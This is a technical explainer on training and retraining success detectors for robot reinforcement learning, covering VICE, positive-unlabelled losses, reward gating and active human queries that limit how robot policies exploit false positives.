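The second average is hard to compute, because a network that scores images cannot generate states that the arm could reach. But a policy trained to maximize the score will go to high-scoring states, so the states it visits can stand in for samples from the model. This explains the odd labelling, in which "failure" means only that a state came from the policy and not from the operator. Once the visited states match the success examples, the two averages cancel and the detector stops changing.

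### The training loop

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Collect success examples, and start with an untrained policy and discriminator.
2. Run the policy and record the states and actions.
3. Train the discriminator to tell the success examples (label 1) from the recorded states (label 0).
4. Update the policy, using a reward calculated from the discriminator.
5. Return to step 2.

The discriminator has a fixed form:

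D(s, a) = p(s, a) / ( p(s, a) + π(a|s) )

The value p(s, a) comes from the network being trained, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to the action. If p is 0.6 and π is 0.2, D is 0.75, so the odds are three to one that the state and action came from the success examples.

The reward is the logarithm of those odds:

log D − log(1 − D) = log p(s, a) − log π(a|s)

which is log 3, or about 1.1, in this case. Averaged over the policy's own behaviour, the right-hand side is the negative of the KL divergence between the policy's distribution and the model's, apart from a constant. The policy therefore earns the most by reproducing the model's distribution, which training has fitted to the success examples.

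With a fixed classifier, the reward is just log p, and the policy does best by spending all its time in whichever state scores highest, even if the score is wrong. VICE adds a −log π term, which rewards variety, and retrains the classifier, which lowers p in states the policy visits more often than they appear in the examples.

The derivation is approximate. It assumes that the policy visits each state as often as the reference robot does and differs only in its actions, but the negatives come from the states the policy actually visits. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this mismatch biases the negatives.

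Luo and colleagues compare VICE to a generative adversarial network (GAN) in their description of SERL. A GAN trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. In VICE, the policy is the generator, and it produces images by moving real objects in front of a camera. A GAN's generator can learn from the discriminator's gradients, which show how to change each pixel. A robot can't change pixels at will, so the policy receives only a score and must learn by trial and error.

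### A worked example with an ideal discriminator

The effect on a false positive is easiest to see if the discriminator looks only at states. Let p₊(s) be the share of success examples that show state s, and π(s) the share of the policy's visits to it. With equal numbers of examples and visited states, the average loss at s is proportional to

−p₊(s) · log D(s) − π(s) · log(1 − D(s))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives the ideal discriminator:

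D(s) = p₊(s) / ( p₊(s) + π(s) )

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) uses the same result for a related method. The result holds if the network is flexible enough and has enough data.

Suppose that every success example shows the mug on the coaster, and that the untrained part of the network happens to give a high score to an arm hovering over an empty coaster. With invented visiting rates, training might go like this:

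| Stage | Visits with mug on coaster | Visits with arm hovering | D, mug on coaster | D, arm hovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | Undefined |
| Exploiting the detector | 0% | 70% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Learning the task | 25% | 5% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Task mastered | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | Undefined |

Before the robot first hovers, the formula gives 0/0 for the hovering state, so the data do not constrain its score. Once the robot visits that state, the denominator becomes nonzero while the numerator stays 0, so the ideal score becomes 0, whereas a fixed detector would have kept rewarding the state.

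Retraining also lowers the score of the true success state. If that state is as common among the policy's visited states as among the success examples, D settles at 0.5 there, because the discriminator has no basis for assigning it to one source over the other. The policy still earns more reward by staying in that state than by moving to a known failure, which scores far lower. But D can no longer be read as a probability of success, and a robot rewarded only when D exceeds 0.85 would receive no reward for a task it had mastered.

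Retraining can also limit the damage from bad success examples. Suppose 5% of the examples show only the gripper, with the mug hidden behind it, and the robot learns to hide an empty coaster the same way. A fixed classifier trained to accept those images would accept the trick every time. If the policy always used the trick, the ideal discriminator would score it at 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05, and a visible mug at 1. The policy would shift back towards leaving the mug visible, until it used the trick about 5% of the time.

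A real network needs many images of a false positive before it lowers the score, and doing so also changes the scores of states that look similar. A mug that overhangs the coaster by a few millimetres looks almost the same as a success, so the network may be slow to learn to tell them apart.

### The maze, ant and pusher experiments

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks:

- **Maze:** A point moves through a small maze to a goal, guided by 64×64-pixel images from above. The detector had 1,000 success examples.
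- **Ant:** A four-legged robot crawls to a goal 3 m away, using its joint angles and coordinates. The detector had 500 success examples.
- **Pusher:** A seven-jointed arm pushes a cylinder to a goal, using images and its joint angles and velocities. The detector had 10,000 success examples.

They compared VICE with a classifier trained once on the same kind of success examples and an equal number of states from a random policy. They trained a third group of policies on the true reward, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 outside it. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five trials, with the spread in parentheses. "Every step" and "at least once" are the two objectives described earlier for turning event probabilities into a goal.

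| Task | Objective | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Every step | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze | At least once | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | Every step | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant | At least once | 3.93 (1.56) | 0.62 (0.55) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher | Every step | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
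| Pusher | At least once | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

VICE clearly beat the fixed classifier on the ant and pusher tasks. With the fixed classifier, the ant ended about as far from the goal as it started, or farther. In the maze, the difference was small compared with the spread between trials.

VICE also did better than the true reward on the pusher task, and on average on the ant task. A robot that never reaches the goal region gets no true reward to learn from, whereas the discriminator's score usually rises on the way there. On the pusher task, VICE performed about as well as the hand-written distance reward. In the maze, where the goal was easier to find, the true reward worked better than VICE.

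These results are good evidence for retraining but weaker evidence of exploitation. The paper reports distances without the fixed classifier's scores, so some policies trained with that classifier may have failed because the reward varied too little to learn from. The fixed classifier was also a weak baseline, because its negatives came only from random movement and included none of the hard negatives that a careful operator would stage.

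VICE also needed a lot of data and training. The pusher task needed 10,000 success images, compared with about 200 for a typical HIL-SERL classifier. Training on the ant and pusher tasks ran for 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps each. Those ten million steps would take about 100 days at the speed of the real mug task.

### Learning from stored experience

Most of that inefficiency came from discarding old data. The original algorithm is *on-policy*, so each update uses only states from the current policy. In 2019, Singh and colleagues made VICE practical for real robots by switching to soft actor-critic, an *off-policy* algorithm that keeps every step in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. The switch required three changes.

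The discriminator's failure examples come from the whole buffer, which contains states from the current policy and all earlier ones.

In principle, the algorithm should correct for this mixture with importance weights. If the current policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 2% of the buffer, each stored copy should count five times. Singh and colleagues leave these weights out because earlier work on imitation learning had found them unnecessary. Without the weights, π(s) in the ideal formula becomes the average over the robot's whole history. A robot that has just mastered the task might have a buffer in which only 20% of the states are successes, so D would be 1/1.2, or about 0.83, instead of 0.5.

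The third change is to sample an action from the current policy for each success image, because the original discriminator compares state–action pairs and a photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't include an action. Singh and colleagues argue that this doesn't change what training converges to, because by then the policy chooses the same actions an expert would.

The discriminator becomes

D(s, a) = exp(f(s)) / ( exp(f(s)) + π(a|s) )

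where f(s) is the network's score for the image alone. The policy receives f(s) as its reward. Soft actor-critic already adds −log π to whatever reward it is given, so the total is f(s) − log π(a|s), the same as in the original method.

The buffer stores no rewards. Whenever the algorithm reuses an old step, it scores the image again with the current discriminator. Once the discriminator learns to reject a false positive, old steps that contain it stop earning reward too.

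In simulation, with only ten success images per task, this version learned to push a mug onto a coaster in all five runs. On a harder door-opening task, it succeeded in some runs, while a fixed classifier almost always failed. On real hardware, this version never succeeded at the mug task without further help from a person.

### How often to retrain, what to keep and how to balance the data

If retraining is too rare, the policy can practise an exploit for a long time before the detector changes. Singh and colleagues retrained after every 1,000 steps, which would take about 15 minutes at the speed of their real mug task. If each round of retraining is too long, the detector can learn to reject everything the robot does, leaving the policy no reward gradient to follow. They tried 5, 10 and 100 updates per round, with 256 images in each update, and found that 10 worked well in nearly every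 case.

A detector retrained only on recent states can forget earlier exploits. Suppose it wrongly accepts both a hovering arm and an arm folded to one side. The policy learns to hover, and retraining lowers the score for hovering. The policy then learns to fold its arm, and the next batch of negatives contains only folded arms. Because this batch has no examples of hovering, the score for hovering can drift back up, and the policy may return to it.

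Keeping the whole buffer prevents this in the ideal case, because a state the robot visited even once keeps a score of 0. In practice, old exploits become rare in a large buffer. If hovering accounts for 500 of 100,000 stored states, just over half of batches with 128 negatives will contain no example of it. An engineer could keep known false positives in a separate store and include a few in every batch.

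*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for real robot arms that leaves stored rewards unchanged when the classifier changes. This gives the network that estimates future reward a stable history to learn from, but any false rewards already in the buffer stay there.

**Class balance.** With k negatives for every success example, the ideal score becomes

D(s) = p₊(s) / ( p₊(s) + k · π(s) )

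With k = 5, the ratio EvoHIL uses, VICE would give a score of 1/6 instead of 1/2 to a success state that the policy visits as often as it appears among the examples. Any cut-off would have to be lower, though the states would still rank in the same order. EvoHIL can still use a cut-off of 0.95 because an operator confirms successes, and confirmed successes enter its training data only as positives.

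Neither Fu and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues report a policy cycling between exploits, so it is unclear how common this is on robots. The following signs are what one would expect from the way the loop works:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The robot settles into one wrong state, then another, then returns to the first | The detector has forgotten old negatives | Keep older states and put known false positives in every batch |
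| The score climbs for a long time while true success stays flat, then drops at the next retraining | Retraining is too rare | Retrain more often |
| Visited states score near 0, and so do success images kept out of training | The detector has memorized its success examples | Use fewer updates or more success examples |
| Obvious failures score about as high as successes | The detector has had too few updates, or the camera doesn't show the difference | Use more updates, then check the camera view |

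Spotting the third sign requires setting aside some success images before training, which is a real sacrifice if there are only 80.

Monitoring is also harder than with a fixed detector, because the score changes meaning at every round. In the worked example, the score for a correctly placed mug fell from 1 to 0.5 while the robot was getting better. Averages from different rounds are not comparable, so regular checks of true success matter more. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of detectors for robot policies, suggests a check that takes less work. At each checkpoint, several other detectors that the policy has never trained against evaluate the attempts that the training detector accepted, and the result is the fraction they reject. A low fraction is only mildly reassuring, since different detectors can share a blind spot, as when ROBOMETER and RoboReward both rewarded the wrong drawer.

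A good result also doesn't mean that the final detector is safe to freeze and reuse. It has learned to reject the exploits that one policy found, and a new policy may find others, as the two-room experiments of McKinney and colleagues suggest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with repaired rewards that mostly worked for new policies trained from scratch, although none of this work involved robot detectors. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair.

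### Fixed and retrained detectors in 2025 and 2026

Most real-robot systems still train a detector once. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang and colleagues describe the usual practice as training the classifier before reinforcement learning starts and then keeping it fixed, even when an operator's later confirmations reveal its mistakes. HIL-SERL works this way. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* also has the engineer choose a rule or a trained classifier before the robot starts practising, and uses rules for its own tasks. SERL offers VICE, which updates the classifier against the policy's own states, but the paper doesn't list it for any reported task. *Physical AI* (2026), an October survey, also uses VICE, by then eight years old, as its example of this kind of updating.

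Developers of general reward models mostly try to prepare for failures in advance. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained its model, VLAC, on many constructed negative examples and mismatched instructions. On four real-world tasks, policies that learned from VLAC improved from about 30% to about 90% success within 200 attempts.

Several reasons likely explain the preference for a fixed detector. It is simpler, and Luo and colleagues showed with HIL-SERL that it can be good enough when a person guides the robot. Its cut-off is also stable, which matters when a detected success ends the attempt. VICE needs many success examples and treats the robot's own successes as failures. Retraining a general model with billions of parameters every few minutes takes a lot of compute, and is especially hard to justify if the model's main attraction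 is that it works without training for each task.

Retraining itself has not disappeared. Newer systems keep the loop but add information about which attempts really succeeded.

*EvoHIL* stays closest to VICE. Frames that the operator confirms become positives, and all others become provisional negatives, so a success that the operator fails to confirm still gets the wrong label. The classifier's own predictions never become positive labels, because a confident false positive could then enter the training data as a success and reinforce itself. The system updates the working classifier only if the new version's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, exceeds 0.92 on held-out data. It then moves the working classifier's weights only a tenth of the way towards the new ones, to avoid sudden changes in the reward. Without the operator's confirmation, the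 robot receives a reward only when the classifier's score exceeds 0.95 for two frames in a row.

Retraining was mainly meant to handle changes in the scene, such as different lighting, rather than exploitation. In one training run on each of two tasks, the retrained classifier's agreement with the operator's confirmations dropped after each scene change and then recovered, while the original classifier's agreement stayed low. The test frames came from the same growing collection as the training data, so these results overstate how well the classifier would do on new images.

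Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence for retraining in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*. Their reward model uses the latest images to estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed. They train it on the policy's own attempts, each labelled with its true outcome, and retrain it as new attempts come in. On real tasks, policies trained with the updated model had success rates 8% to 12% higher than those trained with a fixed version, and 15% to 20% higher in unfamiliar conditions.

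The fixed version had learned from the same accumulated attempts, and the policies had the same training budget, so the advantage seems to come from updating the reward as the policy changes, not just from having more data. But the comparison measured task success, not false positives, so the updated model may have helped by guiding the robot better rather than by preventing exploits.

Tsao and colleagues give the discriminator a smaller role. It learns to tell successful attempts from failed ones, and each new attempt is added to the appropriate group. They clip its log-odds to a fixed range and add them to a true success reward as a bonus for promising behaviour. They prove that, if actions have predictable results, the best policy for the combined reward is also optimal for the true one. A real robot arm learned to put corn in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, succeeding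 more than 80% of the time on each task, and needed far fewer steps than with the true reward alone. A person supplied the true reward throughout, so the discriminator did not replace the success detector.

All three systems need somebody or something to report real successes, which is the work VICE was meant to avoid. Without those reports, more and more successes are mislabeled as negative examples as the robot improves.

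## When real successes are labelled as failures

As the robot improves, more of the states that VICE labels as failures show a mug sitting correctly on its coaster. An ideal discriminator would still score these images at 0.5, but a real network can usually distinguish the operator's images from the robot's by some detail.

Suppose the operator took all 80 success images one morning, and the robot practises in the afternoon. Once the robot can do the task, the mug's position no longer distinguishes the success images from the robot's own, but the light still does. The network can reduce its training loss by relying on the light. It then scores every afternoon image near 0, wherever the mug is, so the policy gets no useful reward. With only 80 success images, the network can also memorize them. Both are forms of *discriminator overfitting*.

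### How the reward fades

Xu and Denil measured this in 2019 on their simulated banana-lifting task. Their standard discriminator came from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which resembles VICE but takes its positive examples from every stage of complete demonstrations. While the policy learned, they checked how often the discriminator classified states from several sources as successes. It always accepted the demonstrations it had trained on and rejected nearly all of a separate set of failures. But it increasingly rejected demonstrations held out of training, an error that the other two results did not reveal.

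Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found the same pattern and traced it to the discriminator memorizing irrelevant details. They trained a simulated arm to lift a block, using 100 human demonstrations. When they added two irrelevant blocks to the scene, the discriminator memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. Its scores for those demonstrations approached 1, while 25 held-out demonstrations scored below 0.5. The robot's best reward in the first 12 hours of training was about 30 out of a possible 200, compared with about 165 without the extra blocks.

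To confirm the cause, they repeated the training with starting positions copied from the demonstrations. The positions no longer distinguished the robot's attempts from the demonstrations, and the robot did much better.

The robot can't change the light or where the blocks start, so it gets no useful reward from a discriminator that relies on them. If the robot can control an irrelevant feature, it may exploit it instead. For example, if the operator's arm is always on the left in the success images, the robot might earn reward by holding its own arm there. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how irrelevant features can draw a policy towards states that don't correspond to meaningful behaviour.

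A reward can also fade when no successes have been mislabelled. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) points out that a classifier can draw its boundary anywhere between the success examples and the robot's early states. Before the robot has ever succeeded, the classifier may therefore give a score near 0 to every state the robot reaches. Correcting the labels of successes would not help in that case.

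### Keeping likely successes out of the negatives

One remedy is to leave the visited states that look most like successes out of the negative examples. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, did this with a software agent that followed instructions to move coloured blocks around a grid. They ranked its stored states by the discriminator's score and used only the lowest-scoring 25% as negatives. The agent succeeded in 99.5% of attempts, and training remained stable. When they kept a larger share, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

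Żołna and colleagues kept successes out of the examples labelled as failures by ending attempts early. They stopped each attempt once the discriminator's score had stayed above that attempt's median for ten steps in a row. With this rule, a simulated arm matched human performance on three tasks. Stopping based on the true reward worked clearly better, but a robot that learns from a detector doesn't have access to it.

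Both methods use the discriminator's scores to guess which states are successes. False positives also score highly, so the methods may withhold the states that retraining is supposed to correct. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that discarding too many states can remove the most informative negatives.

### Treating visited states as unlabelled

*Positive-unlabelled learning* treats the visited states as an unlabelled pool. It needs only an estimate of the share of successes in that pool, written η (eta), so nobody has to identify individual successes.

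Let P be the success examples, U the pool and N the failures in the pool. L⁺ is a group's average loss when its states are labelled "success", and L⁻ is its average loss when they are labelled "failure". A state with score D has a loss of −log D under the first label and −log(1 − D) under the second.

If someone had already separated out the failures, training would minimize

η · L⁺(P) + (1 − η) · L⁻(N)

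Nobody has, but the pool is a mixture of successes and failures, so

L⁻(U) = η · L⁻(P) + (1 − η) · L⁻(N)

Rearranging gives the missing term:

(1 − η) · L⁻(N) = L⁻(U) − η · L⁻(P)

The training loss is therefore

η · L⁺(P) + [ L⁻(U) − η · L⁻(P) ]

The term in brackets is the loss from labelling the whole pool as failure, minus the loss that the pool's successes would contribute. The estimate of that second loss comes from the success examples, so they have to resemble the robot's own successes. If the examples all show morning light and the robot works in the afternoon, the subtraction will be inaccurate.

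With unlimited data, this loss has a simple solution. As before, p₊(s) is the share of success examples that show state s, and π(s) is the share of the pool that does. The ideal score is

D(s) = η · p₊(s) / π(s)

An arm hovering over an empty coaster never appears among the success examples, so it still scores 0. If all successes look the same and make up half the pool, then with η = 0.5 a correctly placed mug scores 1. The method keeps the main benefit of retraining without lowering the score of real successes.

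### Why the loss can fall below zero

The term in brackets estimates a loss on failures. The true loss cannot be negative, but Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* that a flexible network can drive the estimate below zero. When the network memorizes a success example, D approaches 1 and −log(1 − D) grows without limit. The formula subtracts that quantity, so memorizing the examples keeps lowering the total.

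The effect appears in a small invented batch of four success examples and four visited states. Two of the visited states are unrecognized successes, so η = 0.5. Of two detectors, one has learned the task, and the other has memorized the success examples and rejects everything else.

| | Detector that learned the task | Detector that memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the success examples | 0.9 each | 0.99 each |
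| Scores of the two visited successes | 0.9 each | 0.1 each |
| Scores of the two visited failures | 0.1 each | 0.1 each |
| L⁺(P) | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| L⁻(P) | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| L⁻(U) | 1.204 | 0.105 |
| Standard discriminator loss, L⁺(P) + L⁻(U) | 1.309 | 0.115 |
| Bracketed term, L⁻(U) − 0.5 · L⁻(P) | 0.053 | −2.197 |
| Positive-unlabelled loss | 0.105 | −2.192 |
| Same loss with the bracketed term clipped at 0 | 0.105 | 0.005 |

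The standard loss strongly favours the detector that memorized. So does the unclipped positive-unlabelled loss, although its formula is correct on average. Kiryo and colleagues therefore replace the bracketed term with

max( 0, L⁻(U) − η · L⁻(P) )

Clipping alone is not enough, because the memorizing detector still has the lower loss (0.005 against 0.105), although making the bracketed term more negative no longer reduces that loss. The training algorithm therefore reverses its step whenever a batch makes the term negative, changing the network to raise the term. This lowers the scores of the success examples and raises those of the pool. Because small batches can produce slightly negative values by chance, an engineer can set a tolerance, β, and reverse the step only when the term falls below −β.

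Kiryo and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. Without clipping, the training loss fell below zero while the loss on test data rose. The clipped version ended with the lowest test loss. It even did better than an ordinary classifier trained on 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones.

The signs to use when implementing the method for a robot are those in Kiryo and colleagues' paper or the 2020 conference version of Xu and Denil's paper, which agree. In the 2019 preprint, the written-out discriminator formula multiplies the wrong term by η, and the algorithm takes the reversed step on every batch.

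### Results with demonstrations

In the lifting task, the clipped loss largely prevented the overfitting that Xu and Denil had measured. With η = 0.5, the discriminator accepted the training and held-out demonstrations throughout and still rejected the separate failures. It also accepted more of the robot's own states as the policy improved.

Clipping the loss helped the policy more on some tasks than on others. Every method came close to expert performance on walking. On lifting, the robot came close to expert level with the clipped loss and learned much faster than with the standard discriminator. On stacking, the standard discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps, and the clipped version did much better but did not reach the best possible performance. Results with the clipped loss on lifting and stacking tended to level off and eventually decline, so clipping delayed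 overfitting but did not eliminate it.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), a much larger independent comparison, found a smaller advantage. It covered more than 500,000 simulated agents trained on ten tasks. The positive-unlabelled loss was usually no better than other ways of restraining the discriminator, and on the four easiest tasks none of these methods made much difference. The positive-unlabelled loss did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robotic hand. The discriminators received coordinates instead of images, so they had no lighting or background to rely on.

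Orsini and colleagues also found that clipping the loss improved results on the walking and running tasks, but the unclipped loss worked much better on the robotic-hand tasks. The positive-unlabelled loss was also sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate and worked best when it was very low, so someone trying the method should adjust the loss and the learning rate together.

### A gate for unreliable rewards

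Xu and Denil also used positive-unlabelled learning to decide when to trust a separate reward model. Their reward models had learned to predict a graded reward from labelled attempts, and the policies exploited them by hiding objects from the camera, among other things. To prevent this, they trained a second network as a gate:

gated reward = r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Here r(s) is the reward model's prediction, and D(s) is the gate's estimate that the prediction is reliable. The gate's positive examples are the states with reward labels, including failures, because the researchers can check that the reward model is accurate on them. The robot's own states form the unlabelled pool, since some resemble the labelled data and others don't.

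The gate works only if rewards are never negative. With the reward log p, for example, a detector output of 0.02 gives −3.9. Replacing that reward with 0 would give an unfamiliar state a higher reward than a nearly certain success.

Xu and Denil compared the gate with the reward model alone and with a standard gate that labels every visited state as unreliable. They report these results only as curves:

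| Task | Reward model alone | Standard gate | Clipped positive-unlabelled gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Levelled off early | Competitive | Competitive |
| Lifting | Well below training on the true reward | Improved, then gradually declined | Comparable to training on the true reward |
| Stacking | Hid the cubes in the illustrated case | Improved, then levelled off and declined | Reached the best possible performance |

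On the lifting task, neither the unclipped gate nor an ensemble of reward models did better than the baselines. The reward model alone led to poor policies because it gave too much reward, and the standard gate led to similarly poor ones because it cancelled too much reward.

The researchers also tested whether a change in the background would cause errors in the gates. They collected the labelled data with small cubes lying around the arm, then trained the policy with longer blocks in their place. The clipped gate still produced nearly optimal lifting and outperformed the standard gate.

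These results make the gate a promising defence against unfamiliar states, such as one where an object has disappeared from view. It offers less protection when the reward model is wrong about a state that looks familiar. For example, if the robot acts on the wrong object but the scene closely resembles the labelled images, the gate will probably let the reward through.

### Choosing η

In the lifting task, Xu and Denil found that low values of η made the discriminator reject nearly everything, including held-out demonstrations, while high values made it accept nearly everything, including failures. A value of 0.5 correctly separated the demonstrations from the failures and produced the best policy. The gate also worked best at 0.5.

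Let α be the true share of successes in the pool. If η is lower than α, the formula still treats some successes as failures, and the ideal score for a success falls to η/α. With α = 0.8 and η = 0.2, a real success would score only 0.25.

If η is higher than α, the formula subtracts too much:

L⁻(U) − η · L⁻(P) = (1 − α) · L⁻(N) − (η − α) · L⁻(P)

For a detector that separates the groups perfectly, the loss on failures, L⁻(N), is close to 0, so the right-hand side is negative. The reversed step then raises scores in the pool until the detector starts accepting failures. Xu and Denil note that which failures it accepts depends on how the network generalizes. The detector will probably accept those that look most like successes, such as a mug half on the coaster. Overestimating η could therefore create false positives that a policy can exploit.

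Xu and Denil chose η separately for each task:

| Task | η for imitation | η for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lifting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stacking | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Orsini and colleagues found that 0.7 worked well on most of their tasks. None of these values should carry over directly to a detector trained on images of finished tasks. In imitation learning, the positives include early stages of the demonstrations, such as the arm approaching an object. The robot may reach these stages long before it first succeeds. If the positives show only a mug on a coaster, the correct share starts near zero.

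Finding a good value by trial and error also requires several complete training runs, with true success measured in each. This is easy in a simulator but takes a lot of work on a real arm.

### A share that changes during learning

No fixed value of η can be right throughout training. Suppose an engineer sets it to 0.5 for the mug task. When only 5% of the pool shows a correctly placed mug, this is far too high and pushes the detector to accept failures. At that stage, the robot has also found few real successes to compete with a false one. If successes later make up 90% of the pool, 0.5 is too low, and the ideal score for a real success is about 0.56.

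Xu and Denil recognized that η should rise as the policy improves. They suggested a schedule or a running estimate but used a fixed value in their experiments. In the conference version, they called choosing η adaptively an open problem and suggested that the constantly changing data may help explain the late decline in performance.

Other methods mostly avoid the problem instead of solving it:

- Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Classifiers on Positive and Unlabeled Data with Policy Gradient*, train a classifier together with a second network that assigns labels to the unlabelled data, instead of estimating the share of positives beforehand. Their method is for general classification, not for a robot whose data change as it learns.
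- *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) sets the share by hand and finds that results are not sensitive to it. It learns from a fixed dataset, so the true share doesn't change. It also uses the positive-unlabelled discriminator only to find likely failures, then trains the final discriminator on those.
- *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) treats the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture, instead of the robot's states. This helps when some demonstrations are poor, but it does not estimate how often the robot succeeds.

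*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), a general paper on positive-unlabelled learning, still builds on the clipped estimator. No one seems to have tested a way to update η while a robot learns from images.

An engineer could estimate η, the share of the pool that shows real successes, by labelling a random sample before each round of retraining. If 30 of 100 sampled states show real successes, η is about 0.3, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.40. The sample should come from the whole pool, because the current success rate will overstate η if the pool also contains attempts from before the robot improved.

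The labelled states can also help train the detector. Xu and Denil derive a version of the loss that combines known successes, known failures and unlabelled states, but they leave testing it to future work. With this loss, an engineer could label a confirmed exploit as a failure and leave the rest of the pool unlabelled. However, a random sample can easily miss a rare exploit, even if its score is among the highest in the pool.

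## Asking a person about states the detector rates highly

To find a rare exploit with few labels, a person can start by labeling the images that the detector scores highest. Singh and colleagues built the second half of their 2019 method on this idea. At regular intervals, their algorithm picks the recent image with the highest score, asks a person whether it shows a finished task, and uses the answer to correct the detector. Such a request, in which the algorithm chooses what the person labels, is called an *active query*.

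### The query rule

Reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ) starts with an ordinary success classifier, trained on a small set of labelled images. It then repeats five steps:

1. Run the policy for a fixed number of steps and store the images. Train the policy with log p as the reward, where p is the classifier's probability of success.
2. Find the image with the highest p among those recorded since the last query.
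3. Ask a person whether the image shows a finished task.
4. Add the image and the answer to the classifier's training data.
5. Train the classifier a little further and return to step 1.

The engineer sets the interval by dividing the expected length of the run by the number of questions someone is willing to answer.

Most work on active learning uses a different rule and asks about the example the classifier is least sure of. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

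H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

It peaks at 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the classifier is certain either way. The two rules can choose very different images, as three invented failures show:

| Image | Score p | Entropy | Reward log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hovering over an empty coaster | 0.99 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Mug half on the coaster | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Mug beside the coaster | 0.05 | 0.29 | −3.00 |

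The entropy rule selects the overhanging mug for a person to label. That label would make the classifier more accurate, but the policy is moving toward the hovering pose, which earns far more reward and which the entropy rule would select last. Singh and colleagues report that the entropy rule worked poorly, though they give no figures. They argue that the classifier only has to stop rewarding failures, not be right everywhere, and that only states it scores as successes can be false positives. Failures are also much more common than successes in most tasks, so asking about an image with a middling score usually confirms a failure that was doing no harm.

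The rule also finds false positives much faster than random checking. If the robot spends 1% of its time in a false positive state, 25 questions about randomly chosen states have only a 22% chance of including it. If that state has the highest score, the next question will be about it.

Both of the paper's algorithms choose queries by the highest score, although its introduction describes the queries as based on uncertainty. Anyone implementing the method should follow the algorithms.

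### When every answer is yes

The rule becomes less useful once the robot can do the task. Suppose that 60 of the 250 images since the last query show a mug correctly on its coaster, with scores of 0.97 to 0.99. Another ten show the arm hovering over an empty coaster, with a score of 0.95. The algorithm selects an image of a correctly placed mug, and the person labels it a success. This label changes the classifier very little, because the image already had a score of 0.99. The next 250 images look much the same, so the person may use all the remaining queries to confirm the same kind of success. Hovering still earns −0.05 per step, nearly as much as the −0.01 for a real success. With a thresholded reward and a cut-off of 0.85, both would earn 1.

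A false positive that scores slightly below real success can therefore escape the rule indefinitely. How often this happens depends on the top scores rather than the averages. Wrong-drawer failures dominated ROBOMETER's top scores on Luo and colleagues' second drawer layout, so a person asked about the top few attempts would have found the problem almost immediately.

One remedy is to skip images that closely resemble those the person has already labelled. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) suggests a version of this for a related method. It proposes ranking candidates by predicted reward plus their distance from earlier queries, but doesn't test the combination. Another option is to draw at random from all images above the cut-off. In the example, each question would then have a one in seven chance of showing the hovering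 arm, and five questions would have a 54% chance of showing it at least once.

The highest-score rule also never finds successes that the classifier rejects. If a mug with its handle turned away scores 0.1, nobody is asked about it while other images score higher. Because the algorithm picks the images, the share of "no" answers isn't an estimate of the detector's error rate, and estimating that rate still requires a random sample.

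### Combining queries with VICE

RAQ trains on a few dozen labelled images and leaves thousands of others unused. VICE uses all of them by labelling every visited state as a failure, but its only success examples are those supplied at the start. Singh and colleagues combined the two methods as VICE-RAQ. At fixed intervals, a person judges whether the image with the highest discriminator score shows a success. If it does, the image is added to the success examples. Otherwise nothing changes, because the image is already among the failures.

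In VICE-RAQ, only positive answers add information. RAQ uses queries to find false positives, but VICE-RAQ handles those by retraining on visited states and uses queries to find successes instead. Querying the highest-scoring states also works for this purpose, since real successes are rare early in training and most likely to be among the top scores.

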